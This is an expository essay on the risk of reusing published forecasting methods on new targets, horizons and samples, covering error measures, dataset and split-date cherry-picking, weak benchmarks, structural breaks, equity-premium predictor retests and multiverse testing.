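# The downside risk of applying a published forecasting method to new targets, horizons and samples

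## Targets, horizons, samples and the risk of reusing a method

Researchers who propose a new forecasting method normally test it on a limited set of historical series and publish its average improvement over a simple method. Others then use it to forecast different series, look further ahead, or cover years outside the test. The average improvement may not carry over, and in some uses the new method can do much worse than the simple one.

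*Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) gives an example of this risk for forecasts of US GDP growth four quarters ahead. Over 2007–2019, an ordinary neural network's average error was 12% smaller than that of an autoregression, a formula that predicts growth from its own recent values. When the test period is extended to 2022, the network's average error is 46% larger than the autoregression's. BART, a method that sums small decision trees, also had a 12% smaller error than the autoregression over the shorter period, but its error was 19% smaller over the longer one. A user could not have known from the 2007–2019 figures for this target which of the two methods to avoid.

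The longer period adds only eight quarters, because the calculation leaves out 2020. If the autoregression's errors in 2021–2022 were about as large as before, the network's must have been more than three times as large to raise the overall ratio that far. It is harder to say how much of this is due to the network itself. Goulet Coulombe, Frenette and Klieber (2023), whose *From Reactive to Proactive Volatility Modeling with Hemisphere Neural Networks* is the source of these figures, re-estimated their neural networks every two years and the other methods every quarter, so BART had fresher data. That cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the network they designed themselves was also re-estimated every two years and its ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

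### The parts of a forecasting test

The target is the quantity being forecast, here GDP growth. The horizon is the number of periods between the last known data point, called the origin, and the date being forecast. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) point out in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that short-run fluctuations may dominate a forecast one step ahead, while trend and season may matter most 400 steps ahead, so the useful inputs and the best method can differ completely between horizons. The neural network in the GDP example partly illustrates this. One quarter ahead, lengthening the test period moved its ratio only from 0.93 to 0.96.

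The forecaster fits the method on one part of the sample and judges it on a later part. Keeping the two parts separate makes the test "out-of-sample". The forecaster picks a past date, called the origin, fits the method only on data up to that date, forecasts, and compares the forecast with what happened. The forecaster then moves the origin forward and repeats the exercise, either keeping all the earlier data or dropping the oldest observations as new ones arrive. A test from a single origin is quicker, but it may capture only one unusual phase, such as a Christmas season.

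Accuracy on the fitting data is no substitute for out-of-sample testing. The GDP exercise uses two past values of each of 248 quarterly series from 1960 to 2022, or roughly 500 predictors for about 250 quarters. With that many predictors, even a linear regression can fit the past almost perfectly and still forecast badly. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) identify this problem in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* as the reason out-of-sample testing became so prominent in the field.

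The benchmark is the simple method against which the tester measures gains. In macroeconomics it is often an autoregression. Elsewhere it may be the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value. The naive forecast can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each change is pure noise, the naive forecast is the best one possible, and any method that beats it in a test has been lucky. Many financial series are close to random walks. For series with a clear seasonal pattern, the fair benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. A method that beats only the plain naive forecast may have captured nothing more than the seasonal pattern.

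A setting is one combination of target, horizon, sample and any other choices that define a test. The GDP exercise covers five targets at two horizons over two evaluation periods, so it has twenty settings. The design space is the full set of settings in which someone could reasonably use or test the method. It is much larger, and includes other countries, monthly data, forecasts two quarters ahead and future periods. Armstrong (2001) wrote in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that forecasters should ideally evaluate methods in the situations where they will use them. Adopters often cannot do this because outcomes arrive too slowly. A quarterly target, for example, yields four new outcomes a year, so a proper trial in the adopter's own setting could take a decade, and until then the adopter has to rely on results from other settings.

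### Measuring the error

Write y for the outcome and ŷ for the forecast, so that the error is e = y − ŷ. The squared error is e² and the absolute error is |e|. Averaging the absolute errors gives the mean absolute error (MAE). Averaging the squared errors and taking the square root gives the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is in the same units as the target:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |e|  RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ e² )

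RMSE gives large errors more weight than MAE does because it squares them. Four errors of 2 give an MAE and an RMSE of 2, while errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give the same MAE but an RMSE of about 2.6. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises expected squared error, whereas the median minimises expected absolute error. For a spare part that sells in fewer than half of all months, the median is zero, so a forecast of "no sales" every month can have the lowest MAE but be useless for deciding how many to stock.

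Neither measure allows a fair average across targets with different units. Percentage errors look like the obvious repair, but they explode when the outcome is at or near zero. The error ratio is one way round this, and the GDP figures above are ratios of RMSEs. Another is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, introduced. It divides the method's MAE in the test period by the average error that a one-step naive forecast would have made on the fitting data:

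MASE = MAE in the test ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the fitting data

A value of 2 means that the method's errors are about twice the size of those one-step naive errors, but the method is not necessarily worse than a naive forecast over the same horizon. Predicting twelve months ahead is harder than predicting one month ahead, so Hewamalage and colleagues warn that long-horizon values can be far above 1 simply because they are scaled by the errors of an easier forecast.

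Some methods produce a density forecast, which is a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single number. The usual measure for these forecasts is the log score, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability density the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better in this form, though some papers flip the sign. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains that the log score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the distribution they believe in.

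The log score heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose two forecasters both predict growth with a normal distribution centered on 2%, but one uses a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the other 2 points. If growth is exactly 2%, the confident forecaster scores 0.2 and the cautious one 1.6, where lower is better. If growth is −1%, they score 18.2 and 2.7. The confident forecaster would then need more than eleven quarters of exactly 2% growth to make up the difference.

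A method can therefore do well on one measure and badly on another in the same setting. In the GDP exercise, BART's RMSE for unemployment one quarter ahead over 2007–2019 was 13% below the benchmark's, but its log score was worse than the best autoregression's, at 1.87 against −0.18. BART's central forecasts were good but its estimates of uncertainty were poor, so its usefulness depends on which of the two a user needs.

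### Bad periods and bad problems

A method may forecast one target well for years and then fail for a stretch, or it may forecast most targets well and fail on a few. Goulet Coulombe measures both risks, since the same arithmetic works on gains listed by quarter or by setting. Someone already running a forecast can watch its errors and switch methods when they grow, but someone about to adopt a method from a published study has no errors to watch. They need to know how often, and how badly, the method has failed when researchers applied it to other problems. That risk across settings is the main concern here.

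In the GDP case, 2021–2022 was both a bad stretch for a forecaster who had run the network since 2007 and a new setting for a reader of a study whose sample ended in 2019. The bad stretch was quite possibly the result of a lasting change in how the economy behaved.

An average gain can easily hide this kind of failure. The invented figures below show the percentage by which each of two methods reduces error relative to the benchmark in six settings. A minus sign means the method does worse than the benchmark.

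| Setting | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 1 quarter ahead | 6 | 18 |
| GDP growth, 4 quarters ahead | 4 | 15 |
| Inflation, 1 quarter ahead | 5 | 12 |
| Inflation, 4 quarters ahead | 7 | 16 |
| Unemployment, 1 quarter ahead | 3 | 14 |
| Unemployment, 4 quarters ahead | 5 | −45 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |
| Worst | 3 | −45 |

Both methods gain 5% on average. B wins in five of the six settings, so a count of wins favours it, and a study that omitted the last row would report an average gain of 15% for B against 5% for A. But a user forecasting unemployment a year ahead would get an error ratio of 1.45 from B. *ModelRadar* (2025) criticises single averaged scores for the same reason and proposes breaking forecast evaluations down by condition. Measures such as the downside deviation and the Sortino ratio quantify the difference between A and B.

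Whether the worst row should worry a user depends on what they use the forecasts for. A central bank sets interest rates using a few forecasts, and a good year for its housing forecast does not make up for a bad year for its inflation forecast. Goulet Coulombe argues that, for this reason, central banks, finance ministries and asset managers welcome a method that does unexpectedly well but cannot tolerate one that fails severely, particularly when the failure lasts long enough to affect policy.

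Inventory planners may forecast thousands of products, but errors on different products do not offset each other, because surplus umbrellas cannot fill an empty shelf of batteries. Costs are also uneven. A shortage of a critical spare part can stop a factory, while a modest surplus only ties up some money. A planner facing such costs could sensibly choose A over B, and would give up nothing on average by doing so. For a retailer with many small, similar lines, the average is probably the right measure.

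### The methods that recur

Most of the comparisons use the same dozen or so methods. An autoregression predicts the target from its own last few values, and a common quarterly version uses four. A factor model summarises a large set of predictors as a few common movements and adds those to the autoregression. Ridge regression keeps all the predictors but penalises large coefficients, which shrinks them towards zero. Kernel ridge regression applies the same sort of penalty to a curved relationship, in effect forecasting from past periods that resemble the present. Chi and colleagues note that ridge regression and factor models become equivalent in large samples when the predictors move closely together, as macroeconomic series do. Agreement between those two methods is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between less similar ones.

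Three methods use decision trees, which split past data into groups by yes-or-no questions and forecast the average outcome of the matching group. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting some of the earlier trees' error. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) adds up many small trees under assumptions that limit each tree's influence, and it produces a full forecast distribution.

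A neural network passes the predictors through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Unlike a random forest, an ordinary neural network can forecast values outside the range of outcomes in its training data. This may partly explain what went wrong after 2020, when many predictors took values unlike any in the data.

Business forecasting relies on older methods that need only the history of the series. Exponential smoothing (ETS) forecasts from a weighted average of past values, giving older values less weight, and can add a trend and a seasonal pattern. ARIMA predicts changes in a series from its past changes and recent forecast errors. The Theta method splits a series into a long-run trend line and a line that exaggerates its short-run movements, extrapolates each, and averages the two. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues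 (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe exponential smoothing and other simple approaches as quite robust and less prone than complex methods to overfitting, or mistaking noise in the fitting data for a pattern.

Pretrained time-series models are large neural networks trained once on many series and then applied to new ones without refitting. Examples are Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) includes all three in a comparison on demand data from an online marketplace, without training them on any of the marketplace's data. TabPFN, which appears in the macroeconomic comparisons, is a related model trained entirely on millions of artificial data tables.

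Unlike the other methods in the comparison, the Philadelphia Fed's *Survey of Professional Forecasters* relies on people to make the forecasts. It has collected predictions for the US economy every quarter since 1968, and comparisons normally use the median answer. The panellists can draw on news and judgement that the statistical methods lack. But nobody can rerun the panel on a different target or an earlier decade, so an adopter can use only the forecasts the survey collects.

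## Reading the published evidence for a method

Someone who cannot run a long trial of a method usually starts from the paper that introduced it. The average gain in that paper tends to be larger than the gain a later user gets. Part of the difference comes from the researchers' choices, such as which data to show and which rival method to compare against. Goulet Coulombe notes that published studies tend to emphasise favourable cases. The rest of the difference comes from changes in the world after the test ended.

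Showing only the best results can make a method look better than it is. Suppose a new method is exactly as accurate as the benchmark on average, but its gain varies between datasets, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Researchers who test it on thirteen datasets and show only the four best results can expect to report an average gain of about 11%, although a user who adopts the method should expect none. The reported gain would be about 12% with the three best results and about 8% with the six best.

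This can happen without anyone hiding results. If twenty teams each invent a method of this kind and test it on four datasets drawn at random, the luckiest team will see an average gain of about 9%, and that team is the most likely to write a paper.

### Selected datasets

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can change which method looks best. They compared thirteen methods on standard test datasets, including retail sales, tourism, road traffic and electricity transformers. Seven were classical methods, among them ETS, ARIMA, Theta and the seasonal naive forecast, and six were neural networks. They measured accuracy with SMAPE, a percentage error that divides the gap between each forecast and the outcome by the average of the two.

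Roque and colleagues ranked the methods on every subset of a given number of datasets and looked for the subsets on which each method ranked best. This imitates a researcher who has seen all the results and reports only the best few. The study also counts accidental selection as cherry-picking, since a reader of the finished paper cannot tell it from deliberate selection.

With four datasets, six of the thirteen methods (46%) could appear to be the best, depending on which datasets were chosen, and 77% could appear in the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. These numbers of datasets are realistic, because the papers that introduced the neural networks in the comparison typically used three to six. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%, but even with six, 77% of the methods could reach the top three.

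The percentages describe what a selective researcher could show, not how often researchers do this. A method counts as a possible winner if it comes first on just one of hundreds of subsets, and a researcher who picked four datasets blindly would rarely land on that one. The study therefore gives an upper limit on the distortion. It also uses ranks, and tiny differences in error can move a method down several places.

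The rankings of some methods depended much more on the choice of datasets than those of others. ETS shared the best median rank with NHITS, a neural network that builds a forecast by adding together slow and fast movements. The middle half of ETS's ranks covered a narrower range than that of NHITS, which fell to tenth on some datasets, though ETS came twelfth on one. Two other networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last. Even so, a researcher who chose datasets selectively could have shown Informer as the best method on up to five datasets and TCN on up to six.

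A researcher can make even a silly idea look good by choosing which datasets to report. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates this with a mock report on a new method called FQT, which discards the first quarter of every series. The archive holds datasets for classification, which means assigning a whole series to a category, such as a type of heartbeat. In the mock report, FQT beat the standard comparison on all twenty datasets shown. On the full set of 85, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and drew or lost on the other 66, and its losses were generally larger than its wins. On one medical dataset, its error rate rose by 23 points.

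From about 2006 to 2011, the archive's maintainers tried to prevent selective testing by giving access only to researchers who informally promised to test on every dataset. Some tested on a subset anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that a few of them left the archive out of their references to avoid attention. Dau and colleagues accept subsets when researchers justify them, and give the example of a team that used 17 datasets with few cases because its algorithm was slow.

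Requiring everyone to use the same datasets stops researchers from choosing their own, but methods can still become fitted to the shared ones. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, describe how research on long-horizon forecasting settled on a few datasets and four horizons, of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, after the Informer paper used a similar design. Researchers have since built many methods to lower the error on the same data. The designs that survive happen to suit those series, and their squared errors can differ by as little as 0.311 against 0.312. A user with five years of monthly sales and a six-month horizon can learn very little from these comparisons.

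### Selected evaluation dates

Any out-of-sample test needs a date separating the fitting data from the evaluation data. Economists have no agreed rule for choosing this split date. Some reserve the first twenty years for fitting, and others reserve the last ten or twenty for evaluation. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out what happens when researchers try several dates and report the most favourable.

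One study examined a common test of whether an extra predictor improves on a benchmark regression. At the 5% level, the test should wrongly find that a worthless predictor helps in 5% of samples. If the researcher tries every split date between 10% and 90% of the way through the data and keeps the best result, that rate rises to about 15%, and it rises further when the model adds several predictors. To bring it back to 5% for one extra predictor, the researcher must require the best p-value (the chance of so favourable a result if the predictor is worthless) to be below 1.3%.

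The risk of false approval is greatest when the split date is late. Searching only among split dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the data pushes the rate of false approval above 10%, because a short evaluation period contains few outcomes and luck has more influence on the result. A true relationship is easiest to detect with an early split, which leaves a long evaluation period. A paper that reserves only its last few years for testing is therefore weaker evidence than one that reserves several decades, even if both report the same gain.

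When researchers choose a date after reading earlier papers in which certain periods worked well, the field as a whole has searched across dates, even if each researcher tried only one.

Hansen and Timmermann applied the correction to monthly returns on the S&P 500 index from 1926 to 2010. One predictor was the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds. Evaluations starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s gave p-values below 0.05–0.10, while those starting earlier or later were not significant. The lowest p-value was 0.034, which a researcher reporting only that start date would have called significant, but after the correction it was above 0.10. The dividend yield, the past year's dividends divided by the share price, had a lowest p-value below 0.001 and remained significant after the correction.

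Passing this test does not guarantee a useful gain. The test statistic adds up the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's, and divides by the typical squared error:

T = Σ (benchmark error² − model error²) ÷ σ²

In the simplest case, with one estimated coefficient whose true value is zero, T follows the distribution √(1 − ρ) (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ, where ρ is the share of the data before the split and Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. Its mean is ln ρ, about −0.7 when the split falls halfway. A worthless predictor should make forecasts slightly worse, because estimating its coefficient adds error. The test allows for this, so a predictor can pass even if it has improved the forecasts barely or not at all.

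For the dividend yield, T was never above 3.57, so the total reduction in squared error was at most 3.57 months' worth of typical squared error, over evaluation periods of about 100 to 900 months. The dividend yield may well contain real information, but an adopter needs the error ratio to judge whether it is enough to be useful.

### Weak benchmarks

The usefulness of an error ratio depends on the method in its denominator. Suppose a new neural network's error is 20% below an older network's, and the older network's error is 30% above that of ETS on the same data. The new network's error is then 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times that of ETS, so it is slightly less accurate than a method that has been available for decades.

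In long-horizon forecasting, the Informer paper reported large improvements over an older type of neural network, and the NHITS paper then reported errors nearly 20% lower than those of Informer and similar models. Informer is a Transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. Roque and colleagues point to a 2022 comparison in which a single-layer linear model outperformed several Transformers across multiple datasets. Readers therefore can't infer much about the gain over a simple method from a 20% gain over Informer, particularly since Informer came last on some of the datasets in Roque and colleagues' ranking.

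A respectable benchmark can also be weak if nobody has tuned it. The usual baseline in the UCR archive gives each new series the label of the most similar training series, allowing for stretches in time. Dau and colleagues show that small changes to this baseline, such as smoothing the data or using several similar series instead of one, reduce its error on some datasets. They suspect that many of the hundreds of papers that beat the untuned baseline misattribute their gains, and that a one-line change to the baseline might have achieved the same improvement.

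In economic forecasting, the equivalent question is how the researchers set up the autoregression. If they fixed it at four past values but chose the new method's settings from dozens of combinations, some of the reported gain comes from the extra tuning. An adopter who already runs a well-tuned autoregression will not get that part of the gain.

### Changes in the process being forecast

A fair test on well-chosen data can still mislead if the relationship between predictor and target later changes. Economists call a lasting change of this kind a structural break.

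A simple case shows how much change it takes. Let the target depend on one predictor x, measured as a deviation from its average, with coefficient b, and let the coefficient later become b′. A forecaster who keeps using b has an expected squared error of

σ² + (b − b′)² Var(x)

where σ² is the part that nobody can predict. A forecaster who ignores x has

σ² + b′² Var(x)

The method beats its benchmark only if the coefficient in the new data, b′, has the same sign as the original coefficient, b, and is more than half its size. The method therefore loses if the relationship weakens by more than half, even if it doesn't disappear. Refitting the model on new data helps only slowly, because the older observations outnumber the recent ones for many years.

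Hansen and Timmermann's inflation example appears to include a break. They compared an autoregression for monthly US inflation with a version that added four common factors drawn from 131 economic series, using data from 1960 to 2007. The p-values were close to one for evaluation periods starting in the mid-1970s, but fell below 10% for periods starting in the early 1980s, after the Federal Reserve changed its monetary policy in 1979. A researcher who started the evaluation in the early 1980s could have concluded that the factors helped.

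However, the statistic T was about −23 for the earliest start date and only just above zero for the latest. Over the longest period, the factor model's squared errors were clearly larger than the autoregression's. The low p-values were not significant at the 5% level after the correction for searching over split dates. Hansen and Timmermann then dropped all data before 1983 to exclude the policy change, and the factors' best p-value was still not significant at the 10% level. The earlier apparent success may have been due to the policy change, luck, or both.

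### Testing equity-premium predictors again

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on safe short-term government debt. Researchers have proposed dozens of variables to predict it, and others have checked them with later data. In 2008, Welch and Goyal's *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* compared regressions on each variable with the simplest alternative, a forecast equal to the average premium up to the time of the forecast. It concluded that the models had predicted poorly for thirty years, both on the data used to fit them and out-of-sample, and would not have helped an investor who had only the information available at the time.

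Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise for the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones from 26 papers, using data to the end of 2021. Their samples included the period in which the original researchers had found each variable. Even so, more than a third of the new variables were no longer statistically significant in the fitting data, and half of the rest did poorly out-of-sample. At most about a third of the new variables passed both tests, although all 29 had been through peer review.

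*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version of the study by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, uses data to 2020 and sets out criteria for a good predictor. The predictor should be significant in-sample, its coefficient should be similar in the first and second halves of the data, and its out-of-sample R² should be positive and significant. Its success should also not come from a single year. Out-of-sample R² is one minus the ratio of the model's squared error to that of the benchmark, the historical average, so a negative value means that the model did worse than the benchmark.

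The table below shows five of their variables. The last column converts the R² into an error ratio.

| Predictor | In-sample t-statistic | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R² | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption relative to wealth and income (quarterly) | 0.51 | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.57% | 1.06 |
| Factor from many valuation ratios (monthly) | 3.44 | 1.08 | 0.48 | −2.21% | 1.01 |
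| Investment relative to capital (quarterly) | −3.42 | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.26% | 0.99 |
| Short interest (monthly) | −1.28 | 0.06 | −0.39 | 0.74% | 1.00 |
| Company accruals (annual) | 2.98 | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.68% | 0.91 |

The first row is cay, the ratio that Lettau and Ludvigson proposed in 2001. In the first half of the data, high consumption relative to wealth and income preceded high returns. In the second half the coefficient was slightly negative, and over the whole period it was indistinguishable from zero. An investor who used cay to forecast returns out-of-sample would have had squared errors almost 12% larger than one who used the historical average.

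The valuation factor in the second row failed less obviously. Its in-sample t-statistic was high and its coefficient kept the same sign, but its forecasts were worse than the average. The in-sample coefficient uses the whole history, including years that a forecaster at the time had not yet seen. The coefficient also fell by more than half between the first and second halves of the sample, and an old coefficient stops being useful after a fall that large.

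Accruals, the part of reported profits that companies have not yet received in cash, did best by a wide margin. However, the predictor is annual, so there are only a few decades of outcomes to test it against. With 46 variables tested, a handful would also look significant at the 10% level by luck. Only five variables in the table of results were significant in-sample and had a significant positive out-of-sample R² at the same frequency: accruals, company cash flow, consumption growth, the investment-to-capital ratio and the Treasury bill rate.

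The results of the re-tests also depend on design choices. In the version with data to 2020, only 9 of the 29 new variables are significant in-sample at any frequency, which is much harsher than the published article, where "more than a third" had lost significance. One more year of data is unlikely to explain that difference, so changes in test design probably do. In both versions, a small number of variables still perform reasonably well.

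Other economists objected to the 2008 verdict, arguing that no sensible investor would use the raw regressions. In theory, a high dividend yield should predict high returns, so if a short sample gives a negative coefficient, the investor should set it to zero. The investor should also replace any forecast of a negative equity premium with zero, since few people would hold shares if they expected to earn less than on safe debt. With these restrictions, many of the predictors beat the historical average, though only by small amounts.

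Even a small R² can matter in this market. For an investor who weighs average return against variance, a predictor raises the expected excess return by a proportion of roughly R²/S², where S is the market's average excess return divided by its standard deviation. If S is 0.115 a month (about 0.4 a year), a monthly R² of only 0.5% raises the expected excess return by more than a third. This calculation assumes that the relationship is real and stable, which is disputed. The restrictions are reasonable, but researchers proposed them after seeing the unrestricted regressions fail, so the restrictions should ideally be tested on later data.

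Another reply was that out-of-sample tests often miss real relationships, and Hansen and Timmermann agree that such tests generally have weak power. A third group averaged forecasts from many weak predictors. But a relationship too weak to show up in decades of out-of-sample forecasts is probably also too weak to justify changing a working system.

### A new target for an old predictor

The equity-premium tests mostly keep the target and change the dates. Some researchers change the target instead. Many variables, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio, help to predict which shares will do better than others. In *Do Cross-Sectional Predictors Contain Systematic Information?*, McLean, Pontiff and Ringgenberg tested whether averages of such variables over all companies predict the market as a whole. They used several collections of predictors and allowed for the number of variables they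 tried. They found only weak evidence that the averages predict the market, especially out-of-sample.

There is good reason to expect this, because a comparison between companies cancels out whatever affects all of them equally, and that common part is what moves the market. The two targets may have little in common beyond their name and much of their data.

Short interest, the number of shares that investors have borrowed and sold hoping the price will fall, seems to be an exception. In *Short Interest and Aggregate Stock Returns*, Gorbenko (2023) found that high short interest predicted low market returns in 24 of 32 countries, and that the result held in out-of-sample tests. This is stronger evidence than another test on US data because each country is a new setting, although the 32 results are not independent because stock markets move together. The US figures from Welch and colleagues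 are less impressive. Short interest has a positive out-of-sample R², but its error ratio rounds to 1.00 and almost all of its effect appears in the second half of the data.

### Returns that shrink after publication

In financial markets, publishing a forecast can also make it less accurate. If a paper shows that a certain kind of share earns unusually high returns, traders buy it, the price rises at once, and later buyers earn less. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, tried to separate this effect from that of selective reporting.

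"Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?" (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examines 97 variables from 80 peer-reviewed studies that had each reported a statistically significant link with later returns. For each variable, McLean and Pontiff formed a portfolio that bought the fifth of shares with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. They then compared the portfolio's returns in three periods: the original study's sample, the gap between the end of that sample and publication, which averaged 56 months, and the years after publication. Selective reporting should reduce returns as soon as the original sample ends, whereas trading on the result should reduce them mainly after publication, when most traders would learn of it.

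The average portfolio earned 0.582% a month in the original samples. Returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of selective reporting and other statistical bias, because some traders had probably seen early drafts. They treat the remaining 32 percentage points as a lower limit on the effect of trading.

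Several of their other findings support the trading explanation. Returns fell less for portfolios of shares that are costly or risky to trade, where competition should be weakest. After publication, trading volume rose in the affected shares, as did short selling of those with low predicted returns. The decline also persisted when they allowed for a general downward trend over time. Variables with the highest original returns lost the most, but this fits both explanations. Unusually high returns attract traders and are also the most likely to be partly due to luck.

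For readers outside finance, the 26% is the more useful figure. GDP and electricity demand do not change because someone publishes a better way to forecast them, so only the part due to selection should carry over. The 26% is still a rough guide, because it describes portfolio returns, not forecast errors.

A 58% fall in returns after publication can make a once-useful forecast worse than a forecast of zero. A forecaster who still expected the average portfolio to earn its original 0.582% a month would have been about 0.34 percentage points too high after publication, while a forecast of zero would have been only about 0.25 points too low.

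McLean and Pontiff also tested replication by rebuilding the 97 portfolios on the original sample periods. Of these, 85 had a t-statistic above 1.5, a looser standard than the original studies had met. For three variables, the average return had the opposite sign from the original paper, though it was not significantly different from zero. Some of the twelve weaker results came from differences in data or method, such as using rating downgrades by S&P instead of Moody's. Anyone who builds a published method from its description will face similar differences.

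Individual variables do not all follow the average. McLean and Pontiff mention earlier work in which returns to momentum, the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well, rose after the 1993 paper that made it famous. They also mention an earlier argument that funds built on company size and on low price relative to accounting value earned no extra return after publication.

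Later papers seem to need a larger discount than earlier ones. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* studies a large set of published stock strategies and finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much their average return relative to risk falls out-of-sample. The fall grows by about 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. This could be because investors now put more money into newly published strategies, or because researchers with faster computers try more variables before they publish. The fall also depends on the number of operations needed to calculate a variable, which points towards the second explanation, since complicated calculations give more opportunities to fit noise.

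### Questions to ask before trusting an average

A reader can check for most of these problems in the paper, its appendix or its published code. The answers will seldom be complete, and a missing answer is a reason to expect a smaller gain.

- Which datasets, targets and horizons did the researchers test but leave out of the main results, and did they choose the ones they show before seeing any errors? A practical reason, such as a slow algorithm, is acceptable if it has nothing to do with accuracy.

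- What is the average without the best result? Gains of 25%, 4%, 2% and 1% average 8%, but the last three average only about 2%. If the adopter's problem does not resemble the first dataset, 2% is the better guess.

- How many separate outcomes lie behind the evaluation? Ten years of quarterly forecasts sounds like forty outcomes. If the target is growth over the following four quarters, though, neighbouring outcomes share three of those quarters, so there are only about ten that do not overlap.

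- Would the result hold if the evaluation started five years earlier or later? A plot of the running total of the benchmark's squared errors minus the method's shows this quickly. A steady rise suggests a dependable gain, while one large jump means that a single episode produced most of it.

- How much effort went into the benchmark? The researchers should have tuned it on the same data and refitted it as often as the new method. If the adopter currently uses something else, they should multiply the error ratios, as in the ETS example, provided that both ratios come from the same data.

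- Does the paper report the size of the gain, or only that a test found it significant?

- Did the economy, the market or the customer base change during the sample, and does the method still beat the benchmark when the evaluation covers only the years since?

- Has anyone other than the inventors tested the method on data from after the original sample ended? For a pretrained model, those data should also be more recent than anything in its training set.

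- Could people profit by acting on the forecast? If so, the adopter should look for results from after publication and treat the earlier ones as an upper limit.

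## Choosing the settings to test and calculating the gain in each

A reader who still wants to use a method after checking the published evidence can test it in more settings before adopting it. This is called a multiverse analysis. In *Boba*, a paper on software for such analyses, Liu, Kale and colleagues (2020) explain that the analyst lists every reasonable option for each choice in advance, runs the whole analysis for every compatible combination, and interprets all the results together. Researchers usually do this to see whether a finding depends on arbitrary decisions, but a forecaster can do it to find the settings in which a method does worse than the benchmark.

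### Listing and crossing the choices

Suppose a regional government is thinking of using a random forest to forecast its economy. Its list might look like this:

- Targets: employment, house prices, retail sales
- Horizons: 1, 2, 4 and 8 quarters
- Evaluation periods: 2005–2012, 2013–2019, 2021–2025
- Fitting data: all past data, or only the latest fifteen years
- Predictors: regional series only, or regional and national series

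Crossing these gives 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 settings, but some are impossible. If the retail sales data begin in 1995, a forecaster in 2005 could not have fitted a model to fifteen years of them. Removing the eight settings that combine retail sales, the fifteen-year window and the earliest period leaves 136. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, accept such gaps because some combinations are invalid, unjustified or redundant. Other options apply only after an earlier choice; for example, the number of layers matters only if the forecaster uses a neural network.

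The government can choose its fitting data and predictors, but it probably can't choose its targets and horizons, and it can't choose what the economy does next. If the random forest works only with national predictors, the government can use those, but if it works only in calm periods, the government can't remove the risk by changing the settings. It helps to separate these two kinds of result when reading the grid.

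Varying one choice at a time takes fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss interactions between choices. Extracts in Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* describe a study by Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal, who used machine learning to pick stocks. A longer fitting window raised the average return of portfolios picked by neural networks from 0.87% to 1.41% a month, but raised the return of those picked by boosted trees only from 1.41% to 1.45%. Someone who tested the window only with boosted trees would have concluded that it hardly matters.

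*The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for such interactions. A simple model may miss part of the true relationship, while a complex one needs more data to estimate. A longer window supplies more data, but some of it comes from earlier years, when the relationship may have been different. The best window therefore depends on the model, and the two need to be chosen together.

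Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and Lalwani and colleagues warn that running all of them is often too slow with machine learning. They suggest running a small trial to find which choices have large effects, then reporting results for all combinations of those choices only. For an adopter, this is sensible for window lengths and tuning rules but riskier for targets, horizons and periods, because a small trial could easily miss the one combination where the method fails.

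### Setting the rules before seeing the results

The benchmark and the loss should stay the same across the grid unless a reason to change them was written down beforehand. The government also needs a rule for how to treat 2020, when many series moved further than ever before. Goulet Coulombe leaves that year out of the tests on GDP and unemployment. That is defensible, but someone who already knows which method did badly in 2020 is in a poor position to decide whether to exclude it.

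The same file can also record what to do when a model fails to run, which summary to report, and how large a loss would rule the method out. The government might decide, for instance, to reject any method whose error is more than 20% above the benchmark's in a setting it will use. Running the code once on artificial data will show whether it works, without revealing any real results.

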